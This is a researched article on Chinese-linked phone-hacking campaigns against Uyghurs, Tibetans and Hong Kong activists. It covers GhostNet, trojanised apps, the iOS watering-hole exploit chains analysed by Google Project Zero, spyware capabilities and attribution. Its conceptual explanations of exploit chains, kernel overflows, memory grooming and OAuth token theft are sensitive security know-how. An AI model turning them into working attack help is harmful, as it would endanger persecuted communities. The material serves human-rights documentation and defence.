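# Chinese phone-hacking campaigns against Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hong Kongers, and what they mean for technology workers

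## The communities, and how a phone is hacked through a website

Since at least 2016, hackers linked to China have broken into the phones of Uyghurs, Tibetans and supporters of democracy in Hong Kong. They have altered websites these people read, sent them links in chat apps and circulated fake apps containing spyware. Security companies and university researchers have documented many of the attacks in detail. The campaigns also bear on the "proving-ground" claim that attackers try out or improve phone-hacking methods on minorities and exiles and then use them on other targets, including people who work at AI and other technology companies.

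### The targets, and Beijing's interest in them

Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people from Xinjiang, in north-western China. The Chinese government has stepped up its repression there since 2014. Citizen Lab (2024), a research group at the University of Toronto, cites expert estimates that the government detained up to a million people. About 500,000 Uyghurs live abroad, most of them in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. The Tibetan exile community centres on Dharamsala, the Indian hill town where the Dalai Lama and the government-in-exile, now called the Central Tibetan Administration, are based. The Hong Kong targets are people who joined or sympathised with the city's protest movements, beginning with Occupy Central in 2014.

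Most of these people are outside the Chinese firewall, the state's internet filter, or can at least be reached outside it. They use WhatsApp, Gmail and foreign websites. Inside China, the authorities can use more direct methods. Citizen Lab's *Permission to Spy* (2013) mentions reports from Lhasa that the authorities searched the city's monasteries for mobile devices in March 2013. Hacking gives them some of the same access to the phone of a monk in India or a student in Munich.

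Beijing treats all three groups as security matters involving foreign interference. In a white paper of May 2025, according to China Daily's summary, the government accuses certain countries of stirring up disputes over Xinjiang, Xizang (the official Chinese name for Tibet) and Hong Kong. iChongqing's *China Releases White Paper on Hong Kong's Efforts in Safeguarding National Security* (2026) describes another white paper, published in February 2026 and devoted to Hong Kong, as an account of an "unrelenting fight". A British intelligence assessment, quoted in Tibetan Review, lists "Five Poisons" that the Communist Party sees as threats to its power: Taiwanese independence, Tibetan independence, Xinjiang separatists, the Falun Gong religious movement and the Chinese democracy movement. According to an essay in China Leadership Monitor, the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence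 service, watches dissidents and minorities, perhaps because China's leaders are convinced that outsiders support these groups.

Morgret (2017) found in *The Fifth Poison* that the pressure extended beyond activists to Uyghurs abroad who took no part in politics, and that the security services tried to recruit some of them to spy on others. This helps explain the appeal of hacking a community website, which can reach anyone who visits the site.

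In *Your Family Will Suffer*, Hall and Jardine (2021) surveyed 72 Uyghurs in democracies for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, and the Oxus Society, a research group on Central Asia. Of those who answered, 95.8% felt they faced unique digital threats and 73.5% reported experiencing digital risks, threats or surveillance. While 89.7% wanted to learn more about security, only 44.1% thought their host government or police would take their case seriously.

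Hall and Jardine describe the 73.5% once as a share of everyone and once as a share of those who felt threatened. The arithmetic suggests a third possibility, a base of 68 answers. Neither 89.7% nor 44.1% can come from 72 answers, but both fit 68, and 73.5% of 68 is 50 people. The sample was also not random. One questionnaire went out in English to communities in North America and another in Uyghur to communities in Japan, Australia and Europe, but neither went to Central Asia, where most of the diaspora lives. People who already worry about hacking are probably more likely to fill in a form about it, and nobody examined the respondents' devices. Hall and Jardine call the survey small and the data not exhaustive. The survey is decent evidence that fear is widespread among the Uyghurs it reached, but it doesn't show what share of Uyghurs have been hacked.

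### From email attachments to phones

Espionage against Tibetans is much older than the phone attacks. The Dalai Lama's office began to suspect a leak after it emailed an invitation to a foreign diplomat. Before the staff could follow up by phone, the Chinese government had contacted the diplomat's office and warned against the meeting. *The snooping dragon* (Nagaraja and Anderson, 2009) describes the incident. Nagaraja had travelled to Dharamsala in September 2008 to help look for the cause.

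Information Warfare Monitor, a joint project of Citizen Lab and a Canadian consultancy, published the wider investigation as *Tracking GhostNet* (2009). It uncovered a network of at least 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. Close to 30% were high-value machines, in foreign ministries, embassies, newsrooms and Tibetan offices. In one case, the target received an email that appeared to come from a Free Tibet campaign address, with a Word document attached. Opening the document exploited a flaw in Word and installed a program that contacted a remote server. Only 11 of 34 antivirus products recognised the document as malicious. On machines in the network, the operators could search files, log keystrokes and switch on the microphone or camera. The average infection lasted 145 days.

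The hacking could have physical consequences. GhostNet had infected a computer at Drewla, a Tibetan project whose young staff chatted online with people in China. TibCERT, the exile community's computer emergency team, reports in *Cyber Espionage Against Tibetans* (2024) that Chinese intelligence personnel later confronted a Drewla member, a young woman under arrest at the Nepalese border, with full transcripts of her chats over the years.

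For years the attacks hardly changed. TibCERT reviewed 63 public reports and found malicious attachments in 35 of 58 incidents (60%), password phishing in 17 and watering holes (altered websites that the victims already visit) in 15, with some incidents counted in more than one category. Windows computers were the target in 42 incidents, Android phones in seven and iPhones in three. The most common exploit used a Word flaw from 2012 that Microsoft soon fixed, and attackers were still using it in 2016. They put their effort into the emails, which used real documents, anniversaries and news of self-immolations. The count covers only attacks that researchers found and published, so it probably understates attacks on phones, which fewer people were examining.

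When Tibetans changed how they shared files, the attackers changed their methods too. From 2012, a campaign with the slogan "Detach from Attachments" urged people to use services such as Google Drive instead of email attachments. By 2014 attackers were sending malware through Google Drive links, and they later turned to fake login pages that collected passwords for Gmail and other services. The Munk School's *Spying on a Budget* describes one such operation, which had some success even though it cost slightly over $1,000 to set up and needed only basic web skills.

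The documented attacks on phones begin in 2013. In December 2012 a security specialist emailed a member of the Tibetan parliament-in-exile two Android apps, the Korean messenger KakaoTalk and the radio player TuneIn. Tibetans were taking up KakaoTalk because they distrusted WeChat, the Chinese chat app. On 16 January 2013 a prominent Tibetan political figure received an email with the same text and the same two apps, apparently from the same specialist. This time both were trojanised apps, which are working copies with spyware added. Citizen Lab analysed them and concluded that the attackers had probably taken the original message from the parliamentarian's hacked mailbox. TibCERT gives the same account and identifies the impersonated specialist as Lobsang Gyatso Sither of the Tibet Action Institute.

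The altered KakaoTalk collected contacts, call history and text messages. When it received a specially coded text message, it silently replied with the identifiers of the mobile mast that the phone was using. Those identifiers are mainly useful to someone with access to the phone company's systems, such as a government, though Citizen Lab allowed that the attackers might have collected them just because they could. The victim had to let Android install apps from outside Google's store, but many Tibetans had only restricted access to the store and routinely shared app files.

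A second case followed within ten weeks. Kaspersky's *Android Trojan Found in Targeted Attack* (2013) reported that someone had hacked a Tibetan activist's email account and sent its contacts an Android app about a World Uyghur Congress event. Citizen Lab compared the two programs and found different code and servers, so they may well have come from separate attackers.

In Hong Kong the first known case dates from the Occupy Central protests. WhatsApp users there received a link to an Android app that was presented as a tool from Code4HK, a group of volunteer programmers, for coordinating the movement. The app was spyware, and Code4HK denied having made it or sent the message, as Security Affairs' *China replies to Hong Kong protests with spyware, MITM and censorship* reported. Lacoon Mobile Security's *Lacoon Discovers Xsser mRAT, the First Advanced Chinese iOS Trojan* describes a related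 program for iPhones that the firm found on the same server. The Register reported the news on 1 October under the headline *You dirty RAT! Hong Kong protesters infected by iOS, Android spyware* (2014), which goes further than Lacoon's evidence for iPhones. The iPhone program worked only on jailbroken devices, whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions, and Lacoon did not know how it was meant to reach anyone.

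So there is good documentation of the attempts, but not of the number of victims. All of these programs were also limited because a person had to install them. Kaspersky predicted in 2013 that attackers would eventually move on to exploits, code that uses a software flaw to make a device do something its owner did not allow.

### From a web page to spyware

An exploit can hack a phone when its user opens a web page. The attackers still need to bring the victim to that page. If they use a watering hole, a compromised site that the victim already visits, they don't have to write a lure. In an early case, aimed at computers, attackers altered only the Chinese-language version of the Central Tibetan Administration's website. TibCERT believes they were targeting Tibetans inside Tibet and China, who use that version most.

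A phone is harder to hack than an old copy of Windows because it has several layers of protection. An attacker therefore runs several exploits in sequence, called an exploit chain, and each one removes a layer. *Missing Link* (Marczak, Hulcoop and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a good example, a chain that somebody sent to Tibetans in November 2018.

1. The victim's browser loads a page with two frames. One fills the screen with a harmless article. The other is invisible and fetches a script from a different site. The attackers' server first checks what is calling: in 2018 it gave the hostile page only to iPhones that reported iOS versions 11.0 to 11.4, and sent other devices straight to the harmless one.
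2. The script attacks the browser. Browsers run small programs that web pages supply, and a flaw in the part that runs them can let a page interfere with the browser's memory until the phone executes the attacker's own instructions. The 2018 flaw was in JavaScriptCore, which does this job in Apple's browser.
3. Those instructions are still inside the sandbox, the restrictions that keep an app or web page away from the rest of the phone. They cannot yet read the owner's messages. A further exploit has to break out.
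4. The usual way out leads through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides what every program may touch. Steps three and four often come to the same thing, since an attacker who controls the kernel can lift the sandbox.
5. The chain now installs the implant, the spyware that stays running. The 2018 implant gathered location, contacts, call history, text messages and data from other apps.
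6. The implant sends its haul to a command server, from which a finished implant also takes orders. The 2018 sample could barely do the latter, and Marczak and colleagues judged it an early version of a program that Google had found in attacks on visitors to compromised websites.

The phone's owner sees only the article. An investigator may not see much more. The browser and the attackers' server agreed on an encryption key before the server sent the exploits, so a recording of the network traffic was not enough to recover the code.

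This chain was an n-day attack: it used flaws that were already fixed or public but still worked on phones without the update. Apple had fixed the flaws in July 2018, four months earlier. A staff member of a Tibetan human rights group opened the link but came to no harm because the phone was running iOS 12.0.1. Updating does not protect against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. TibCERT gives an example from 2022, when a group that researchers call TA413 targeted Tibetan organisations through a zero-day in a Sophos firewall. Zero-days lose much of their value once the maker learns of them, so attackers have a reason to use them sparingly. N-days are cheaper, and they work for as long as people put off updates.

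The 2018 attack was also one-click. The staff member had to open a link, and someone posing as an Amnesty International researcher named "Jason Wu" tried to persuade them to do so over WhatsApp. A zero-click attack needs no action from the victim. It might arrive as a message that the phone processes on receipt. Watering holes don't fit neatly into either category, because the victim has to visit the site but the attacker doesn't have to persuade them to.

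### How firmly anyone can say who did it

TibCERT separates technical attribution, which groups attacks that seem to share an author, from political attribution, which connects that author to a government. Technical attribution is routine. Marczak and colleagues called the group behind the 2018 messages POISON CARP and tied it to attacks on Uyghurs with three pieces of evidence. Apple confirmed that part of the exploit chain was identical to one Google had described. The implant looked like an earlier version of Google's sample. The web domain that served the iPhone exploit to Tibetans also appeared in the code of a hacked Uyghur website that the American security firm Volexity had examined. Any one of these could be a coincidence or a borrowed tool. Together they are strong evidence, although Marczak and colleagues did not rule out a coordinated set of operators instead of a single one.

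One group can end up with several names because each research team labels the cluster of attacks it can see, and no two teams see the same ones. Volexity called its cluster Evil Eye and later renamed it EvilBamboo. Citizen Lab's POISON CARP and the security company Trend Micro's Earth Empusa overlap with it, but nobody outside the group can check that the names cover exactly the same people.

Political attribution is harder. GhostNet is still the best example, because two teams investigated the same break-in and reached different conclusions. Nagaraja and Anderson blamed "agents of the Chinese government". They cited logins from internet providers operating in Xinjiang, where police and intelligence units that deal with Tibetan campaigners are based, and stolen files sent to Sichuan, home of the intelligence unit assigned to the Dalai Lama's office. Information Warfare Monitor agreed that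 the circumstantial evidence pointed most strongly to the Chinese state, but stopped short of blaming it. Criminals might have stolen the files to sell, patriotic hackers might have acted on their own, or another country might have routed its operation through Chinese machines. China denied any involvement, according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard.

The diplomat's story is the best evidence for the firmer verdict, since it suggests that Chinese officials knew what was in a private email. But it doesn't show who stole the email or whether anyone ordered the theft. Nagaraja and Anderson conceded that a capable, motivated individual could have carried out the whole attack.

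TibCERT relies heavily on the choice of victims when it attributes attacks to China. It argues that exile charities have little worth stealing for money, so few others would have a reason to attack them. This is a reasonable argument for a Chinese political motive, but it isn't enough to identify the agency responsible. Freedom House names the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Public Security and the army among the agencies behind espionage and cyberattacks on exiles, and a contractor or freelancer could be working for any of them. The published evidence usually links an attack to China without showing which agency ordered it. The exceptions rest on other kinds of evidence. The American firm Mandiant traced a group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, and US prosecutors later indicted five of the unit's officers by name. APT1 had also attacked a Tibetan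 human rights organisation.

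## The iPhone attacks on Uyghur websites, 2016 to 2019

Early in 2019 Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, found a small collection of hacked websites that were attacking their visitors' iPhones. Loading a page was enough to trigger the attack, whereas victims in the older Tibetan cases had to open an attachment or install an app. Ian Beer (2019) of Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, estimated that the sites received thousands of visitors a week. The attackers' server attacked any iPhone it could, without selecting particular people, and installed an implant if the attack worked.

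Google's two teams collected five complete exploit chains, which together covered almost every version of iOS from 10 to 12. The chains used 14 flaws: seven in the browser, five in the kernel and two that let the attackers escape the sandbox. At least two of the 14 were still zero-days. Google reported these to Apple on 1 February 2019 with a seven-day deadline, and Apple fixed them on 7 February in iOS 12.1.4, an update outside its normal schedule. Project Zero published a series of technical posts on the campaign on 29 August.

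### Five chains for successive versions of iOS

Each chain began with a browser exploit and ended with the implant. The table lists the steps in between. For each chain, the dates run from the release of the first iOS version it could attack to the release of the first later version it could not.

| Chain | iOS versions | Dates | Type of flaw after the browser stage | Separate sandbox escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
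| 1 | 10.0.1 to 10.1.1 | 13 September to 12 December 2016 | Kernel: overflow in the graphics driver | No |
| 2 | 10.3 to 10.3.3 | 27 March to 19 September 2017 | Kernel: counting error that frees memory still in use | No |
| 3 | 11.0 to 11.4 | 19 September 2017 to 9 July 2018 | Sandbox: missing limit check in a message system. Kernel: video driver frees the same memory repeatedly | Yes |
| 4 | 12.0 to 12.1 | 17 September to 5 December 2018 | Sandbox: settings service frees memory still in use. Kernel: driver copies data without checking its length | Yes |
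| 5 | 11.4.1 to 12.1.2 | 9 July 2018 to 22 January 2019 | Kernel: counting error in an unfinished feature | No |

Beer's timeline of these versions has one gap, from 12 December 2016 to 27 March 2017, when iOS 10.2 and its minor updates were current. One of the browser exploits worked on iOS 10.2, so the attackers apparently lacked a way into its kernel, or had one that Google did not find. The attacks also did not work on the newest iPhones of 2018, the XS and XR. Beer's colleague Samuel Groß (2019) analysed the browser exploits and found that the code aborted when it ran on the phones' A12 chip, which had a new protection against injected code.

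Chains 1, 2 and 5 needed no separate sandbox escape because the sandbox let web pages directly access the faulty part of the kernel.

Chains 2 and 5 exploit counting errors in the kernel, which tallies how many parts of the system are using an object and frees the object's memory when the tally reaches zero. If faulty code subtracts two where it should subtract one, the kernel frees memory that something still relies on. An attacker who quickly fills that memory with other data can get the kernel to treat the data as the original object. Beer had been auditing iOS for such errors since late 2016. He recounts in *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 2* (2019) that he found the chain 2 flaw independently and reported it to Apple on 30 October 2017, by which time the attackers seem to have dropped it.

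Several of the flaws were embarrassing for Apple. Google Project Zero's *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 3* (2019) traces the sandbox escape to a rewrite of the code that handles messages between programs. The old code rejected every message type above a certain number, but the new code rejected only that number. In chain 4, a driver began by copying a block of memory whose length the caller could set to anything, a flaw that Beer's *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 4* (2019) calls easy to find and exploit. The chain 5 flaw, which a researcher also used to win a Chinese hacking contest in November 2018, was in a feature that Apple had left unfinished since 2014. According to Beer's *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 5* (2019), any Apple developer who had tried to use the feature would have crashed the phone at once.

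So finding these flaws did not always take rare talent. It was harder to turn them into exploits that worked on 11 or more iPhone models and a succession of iOS versions, and the attackers kept working at it. They replaced chain 4 with chain 5 while Apple still did not know about the chain 4 flaws. Beer thinks they switched because chain 5 was far more reliable and needed one flaw instead of several.

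### From a miscounted list to control of the phone

In Chain 1, a small mistake in the graphics processor's driver could let an attacker take over the whole phone. The driver reads lists from memory that it shares with the web page's process, so an attacker who has already taken over that process controls what the lists contain. Each list is made up of records, and each record holds a number of entries.

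As Beer explains in *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 1*, the driver reads the number of records and reserves kernel memory for six entries per record. But a record can hold seven entries, and the driver doesn't check for a seventh. Given ten full records, it reserves space for 60 entries and writes 70. The last ten overwrite whatever the kernel has stored next to the reserved block. The attackers could choose how many records to send and how many of them had a seventh entry, so they controlled the size of both the block and the overflow.

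An overflow like this would probably just crash the phone unless the attackers could place a useful object next to the driver's block. They first filled a stretch of kernel memory with objects of a suitable size, then freed some of them to leave gaps. If the driver's block landed in one of the gaps, the extra entry would replace an address stored in the object beside it, and the kernel would follow the false address. Several more replacements of the same kind let the attackers read and write kernel memory as they liked. Just before triggering the flaw, the exploit starts roughly 100 parallel tasks, which puzzled Beer at first. He found that they were a way of laying out the memory, which he calls novel but very fragile.

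After that, the attackers didn't need to exploit any more flaws. They gave the web page's process the privileges of the first program that iOS starts, which freed it from the sandbox. iPhones normally run only software with an approved signature, so the attackers added the implant's digital fingerprint to the kernel's list of trusted programs. Then they saved the implant in a temporary folder and started it with full privileges.

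Chain 1 stopped working with iOS 10.2, but Apple's first patch left a close variant of the flaw open until iOS 12. Beer notes that minor changes would have kept the exploit working for years. None of the later chains that Google collected used the variant, so the attackers may have missed it. Web pages no longer have a direct route to the graphics driver, because Safari now reaches the graphics hardware through a separate process with its own sandbox. Beer (2023) describes a later attack in which the hackers needed an extra exploit to get into that process.

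### When the attackers wrote the chains

Beer concluded from the methods in the code that the attackers probably wrote each chain at about the time the iOS versions it targeted were current, and that they had therefore been able to attack fully updated iPhones for at least two years. Chain 1 takes over the kernel's control channel, which Apple did not begin to protect against such use until iOS 10.3. Chain 2 forces the kernel to tidy its memory by calling a function that Apple removed in iOS 11. Chain 3, written for iOS 11, gets the same result more slowly by using up the phone's free memory. From chain 2 onwards, the attackers also left a mark on each infected phone so that they would not attack it again on the next visit.

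The five chains appear to have been developed gradually. A programmer who wrote them all in late 2018 would probably have used the later, better methods throughout instead of inventing chain 1's fragile one.

The surviving code doesn't prove that anyone was hacking fully updated iPhones in the autumn of 2016. Groß found that the trigger in the earliest browser exploit is almost identical to a test that the developers of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, published with their fix on 11 March 2017. This is the only one of the seven browser exploits that covers iOS 10.0 and 10.1, so chain 1 in the form that Google collected probably dates from March 2017 or later. By then iOS 10.2 had been out for three months, and the chain could only have worked on phones whose owners had not updated. The kernel part may well be older, and the attackers could have swapped a newer browser exploit into an existing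 chain, as Groß saw them do repeatedly.

It is also unclear whether the attackers could hack updated iPhones in the summer of 2018. Only chain 5 covers iOS 11.4.1, which was current from 9 July to 17 September, but Beer describes chain 5 as the replacement for chain 4, which was for iOS 12. If chain 5 did come later, the attackers may have had nothing that worked on an updated phone that summer, and used chain 5 only afterwards on people still running the old version. Beer's timeline shows which versions the chains could attack, but it is weaker evidence of when the attacks happened.

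Whether a flaw was a zero-day also depends on those dates, and Groß could not tell for many of the browser flaws. WebKit's source code is public, and its developers often published a fix weeks before Apple sent it to phones. For the seven browser flaws, the wait ranged from 40 to 92 days, during which attackers could study a fix that iPhone owners could not yet install. Groß estimated that someone with a working exploit for an older flaw would need only a few days to substitute the new one, and he thought the attackers had probably done so at least some of the time.

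The evidence that the kernel flaws were zero-days is firmer for chains 2 and 4. Beer reported the chain 2 flaw in October 2017 and Apple fixed it that December, so anyone who used the chain between March and September 2017 was almost certainly using a zero-day. Chain 4's two flaws outside the browser, the sandbox escape and the kernel flaw, were both unpatched when Google found them.

None of the five chains, as collected, would have worked on a fully updated iPhone on 1 February 2019. Such a phone ran iOS 12.1.3, which fixed the last of the browser flaws and the chain 5 flaw, and the chain 4 code did not support that version. Google was still right to hurry, because with one new browser exploit the attackers could have used the two flaws that were still unpatched again.

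### What the implant took

The implant first uploaded the phone's contacts, call history, text messages and their attachments, notes, voice memos, photos and email, along with its serial number, phone number and SIM card number. It then contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds for commands. The operators could ask for the phone's location as often as once a minute. Beer carried an infected test phone on a trip to Amsterdam, and the resulting map showed his hotel, a theatre and the pancake restaurant where he had eaten.

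WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage encrypt messages between sender and recipient, but the phone decrypts them for its owner to read and keeps the readable text in a database, which the implant copied. The implant also had a list of 13 apps whose data it always took if they were installed. The list included WhatsApp, Telegram, Gmail, Facebook and Skype, as well as the Chinese services WeChat, QQ Mail and NetEase Mail Master. Signal was not on the list, but the operators could request the data of any app on the phone.

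The most lasting loss was the keychain, where an iPhone stores passwords and access tokens. When somebody logs in to a service, the service issues a token, which the app sends with each later request in place of the password. The service treats anyone who holds the token as the logged-in user. Beer took a Google token from the keychain of his own test phone and used it on a different computer to open the Gmail inbox, without needing the password or the phone.

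The implant did not survive a restart, so the spyware was gone until the phone's owner next visited an infected site. This may not have mattered much to the attackers if people read the site regularly. The stolen tokens also kept working after a restart, until they expired or somebody revoked them. The attackers could therefore still have read a victim's email after the victim updated to a safe version of iOS.

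The attackers broke into phones to get at encrypted conversations, but the implant sent everything to the server without encryption. On an open Wi-Fi network, people nearby could have read the stolen messages, as could the network's operator and every company that carried the traffic.

This carelessness is odd given the skill that went into the exploits. To make chain 3 work, someone devised a way to search about a million possible positions in the phone's system code for one fragment that would do what they needed. Beer calls the result "quite neat". By contrast, three of the implant's 18 commands did nothing, and its programmer left in the log messages that developers use for testing, so anyone who connected an infected phone to a Mac could read what the spyware was doing.

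Beer does not say who built which part, and the code allows more than one explanation. One group may have made or sold the exploits and another, less skilled, added its own spyware, which would explain the mismatch well. But an organisation with good exploit developers and mediocre app developers would leave the same traces. The exploit file contained the implant and registered it with the kernel as trusted, so the people involved at least had a working arrangement. Some of the crudeness may have come from saving effort. iPhone owners cannot list the programs running on their phones, and Beer suggests this is why the implant makes no attempt to hide. Saving effort is a less convincing explanation for the missing encryption, which exposed the operation to anyone watching the network.

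### Who the victims were, and how many

Google did not name the websites or the people who used them. Beer wrote of "certain communities" and said that a person might become a target just by being born in a certain region or belonging to a certain ethnic group. On Saturday 31 August, two days after Google's posts, TechCrunch cited unnamed sources familiar with the matter in reporting that the sites were part of a state-backed campaign against Uyghurs. The Next Web's *iPhone spyware campaign reportedly targeted Uyghur Muslims for 2 years* (2019) quotes the report. According to SiliconANGLE (2019), TechCrunch's sources also said that the sites had infected other people because the sites appeared in Google's search results.

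On 1 September, Forbes reported that its own sources had confirmed the account and said the same websites had also attacked Android phones and Windows computers. Microsoft was doubtful, saying in a comment printed in Computing's *Chinese authorities behind two-year old iOS hack* that Google's post was specifically about iPhone exploits and that Google had not told Microsoft of anything similar.

At this point the identification of the victims depended on the news reports' unnamed sources, and Marczak and colleagues noted this limitation when they linked the campaign to the messages sent to Tibetans. On 6 September, Apple confirmed in *A message about iOS security* (2019) that the attack had affected "fewer than a dozen websites that focus on content related to the Uighur community". Apple did not say who was behind it, so the claim that the Chinese state was responsible still came from the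 unnamed sources.

But Apple issued the statement to correct what it called a false impression of mass exploitation, not to help the Uyghurs identify their attackers. It wrote that the attack was "narrowly focused" and that all the evidence indicated the websites had been active for roughly two months, not two years. Apple also said it had fixed the flaws within ten days of learning about them and was already working on them when Google contacted it.

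Apple and Google disagreed less about the facts than the headlines suggested. Google's "small collection" of websites is compatible with Apple's figure of fewer than a dozen. Segarra (2019), in *Apple Accuses Google of ‘Stoking Fear Among All iPhone Users’*, contrasts their accounts of the repair. Apple said it fixed the flaws within ten days of learning about them, while Google said it reported them on 1 February and Apple released the fix on 7 February. Both accounts could be true if Apple learned of the flaws around 28 January, a few days before Google's report. BGR pointed out that Apple had not made clear whether its own engineers had found the flaws or an outsider had reported them.

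Google and Apple gave different lengths for the campaign because they were measuring different things. Google's two years covered the time the group had been building exploits and trying to hack iPhone users, while Apple's two months covered only the time these particular websites were attacking visitors. Both could be right if the attackers had used other sites, or the same ones at other times, before Google noticed them. Apple published no evidence for its figure, which also doesn't explain why the attackers had exploit chains for iOS versions going back to 2016. But Google inferred its figure partly from code, and neither company showed that an infected Uyghur website was online in, for example, the spring of 2017.

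Nor did either of them say how many phones the attackers had hacked. The thousands of weekly visitors Google reported must have included repeat visitors, people using Android phones or computers, and people whose iPhones the exploit chains could not attack. There could have been far fewer infections than visits, though the number could still have been large relative to the size of the communities.

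Part of the dispute was about wording. Apple objected to the idea that the attackers could "monitor the private activities of entire populations in real time". Beer had used those words to describe what such a capability would be worth to its owner, and he did not write that the group had infected an entire population. But he had also called the attacks "indiscriminate" without naming the sites, so ordinary iPhone owners had no way of knowing that the danger was limited to a handful of pages for Uyghur readers. The attackers chose those pages very selectively, but did not discriminate among the people who visited them. Bruce Schneier's headline on Schneier on Security was *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs*, and the hack probably was massive for the people who read these websites.

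Google told The Verge that "we stand by our in-depth research", which it said was written to focus on the technical aspects, according to MacRumors' *Apple Disputes Some Details of Google's Project Zero Report on iOS Security* (2019). That did not answer Apple's point about the two months. Apple fared worse in public. BetaNews' *Apple criticized for insensitively downplaying Google's iOS vulnerability revelations* reported complaints from security experts, including Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Apple's statement reassured most of its customers by saying that the victims belonged to a persecuted minority, but it included no advice for that minority.

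### The cost of watching one more person

Beer wanted his readers to think about the marginal cost of iPhone attacks, meaning what it costs to watch one more person once the tools exist, rather than about the "million dollar dissident". That phrase suggests that iPhone attacks are so expensive that governments must save them for a few important people. It goes back to the case of Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates whose iPhone somebody tried to hack in 2016 with an exploit chain thought to be worth about a million dollars.

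If an exploit chain costs F to develop and each victim adds a cost of c, watching n people costs F + cn, or F/n + c per person. A watering hole keeps c low because the attackers don't have to write lures. If a chain cost $2 million and infected 10,000 phones, development would come to $200 a phone, and the next phone would add almost nothing. The number of phones is invented for this example, since nobody has published the real one. Beer declined to argue over whether the exploits had cost $1 million, $2 million or $20 million. He thought all of these prices were low for the ability to monitor whole populations.

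Development also takes less work over time. After a certain point, the chain 3 code is almost entirely copied from chain 2. The post on chain 3 cites this as an example of marginal costs, because once the attackers have found a way around one of Apple's defences, they can use it again with the next flaw.

Infecting more phones has two drawbacks for the attackers. Someone has to read what the implant sends back, in Uyghur and other languages, although a government can store the data and search it later when it becomes interested in a particular person. Each extra phone also raises the chance that the attack is discovered, which would spoil the exploits for every target at once. Beer called the campaign a failure for the attackers because Google caught it.

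The attackers seem to have accepted that risk readily. They put exploits for unpatched flaws on public websites, where any security researcher with an iPhone could have come across them, and let the implant send stolen data in plain text. Perhaps they expected few people to examine Uyghurs' phones, or perhaps they were finding enough new flaws to replace the ones they lost. The move from chain 4 to chain 5 is some evidence for the second. If exploits were that easy to replace, the attackers had less reason to save them for more valuable targets. Nothing in the five chains restricted the exploits to Uyghurs, so anyone who put the same code on a different website could have used it on that site's readers.

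## The linked attacks on Android phones and on Tibetan leaders, 2018 to 2019

Google's posts of 29 August 2019 dealt only with iPhones. On 2 September, Volexity published *Digital Crackdown*, which described hacked Uyghur websites that attacked Android phones. On 24 September, Citizen Lab published *Missing Link*, on the WhatsApp messages sent to Tibetan leaders. The attackers had used one of the five iPhone exploit chains that Google had described, along with an Android kit that nobody had described before. The three teams had investigated separately, and Citizen Lab supplied most of the evidence that connects their cases.

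### Hacked Uyghur websites and Android phones

Volexity identified at least 11 Uyghur websites that attackers had altered. Some of the activity went back at least four years, according to The Next Web's *Surveillance campaign targeting Uyghur Muslims affected not just iOS, but Android too* (2019). China's firewall blocked all 11 sites, so the attackers were mostly watching Uyghurs abroad. The number fits Apple's statement that the iPhone attack had affected fewer than a dozen sites, but Apple never named those sites, so outsiders cannot check whether they are the same ones.

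Several of the 11 sites carried Scanbox, a tool for profiling visitors. It runs in the visitor's browser from a hidden frame and records details of the browser and system, according to *Large scale and powerful cyber surveillance by China* (2019), a memo by CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions. It can also log keystrokes and deliver further malware. The profiles help an attacker who has a limited number of exploits identify which visitors' devices those exploits would work on.

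For visitors with Android phones, hidden frames in the hacked pages loaded an exploit, sometimes from domains that the attackers had registered to resemble those of Google, the Turkistan Times and the Uyghur Academy. In two of the names, an "l" replaced an "i", which an administrator skimming the page's code could easily miss. The attackers collected information from hacked devices, including identification numbers, phone numbers, locations and usernames, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of websites related to Uighur communities* (2019).

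The attackers used some of the hacked pages to target Google accounts instead. These pages sent visitors to another page that asked them to give an app permanent access to their Gmail. Such requests use OAuth, which lets people connect an outside app, such as a calendar, to their account without giving it their password. The victim logs in on Google's real page, enters a second code if the account requires one, and agrees to the request. Google then issues the app an access token. The attackers don't break either authentication factor, because the victim completes both steps before approving the app. CERT-EU nonetheless describes this as a compromise of Google's two-factor authentication.

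Volexity concluded that at least two Chinese groups were involved. It named the one behind the Android attacks Evil Eye and could not identify the other. The Next Web reports that Volexity based its conclusion on how the attackers delivered malicious code through the websites. Different methods on the same set of sites usually mean different teams, although one large organisation could use them all. The security researcher Bambenek (2019), in *I Got 99 Problems but an 0Day Ain't One*, noted that Scanbox had appeared only briefly and thought it might point to Comment Crew, another name for APT1. This is weak evidence, because tools can pass from one group to another. Two groups on the same websites may also be working separately, since a poorly defended site that one group can break into is probably open to others.

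### The messages to Tibetan leaders

In the Tibetan campaign, the attackers approached people one at a time. Between 11 and 14 November 2018, Marczak and colleagues recorded 15 attempts to hack the phones of people at the Dalai Lama's private office, the Central Tibetan Administration, the parliament-in-exile and Tibetan human rights groups. Two more attempts followed in April and May 2019. Most targets held senior positions. The attackers used seven false identities with Hong Kong phone numbers to send WhatsApp messages, posing as journalists, staff of international charities, volunteers or tourists visiting India.

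Of the 17 attempts, 12 contained links to the iPhone exploit and four contained links to Android exploits, which leaves one unexplained. TibCERT's *Tibetans targeted by spyware for Iphone and Android* (2019) instead counts 12 iPhone and three Android attempts in November alone. That accounts for all 15 attempts that month and would make the April link a thirteenth iPhone attempt. The difference doesn't affect any of the conclusions.

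Targets remembered clicking the link in eight of the 15 attempts in November. Nobody was infected, because the exploits did not work on the targets' versions of iOS or Android. But this was a very high click rate for a community that had faced espionage for ten years. Marczak and colleagues thought that Tibetans had learned to be suspicious of emails and attachments but did not expect attacks on their phones. A chat also gives an attacker time to put the target at ease, which is harder to do by email.

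There may have been other targets who never reported a message. By 6 September 2019, the link-shortening service Bitly had counted 140 clicks on the shortened iPhone links, though many of these could have come from researchers testing the links or people clicking more than once.

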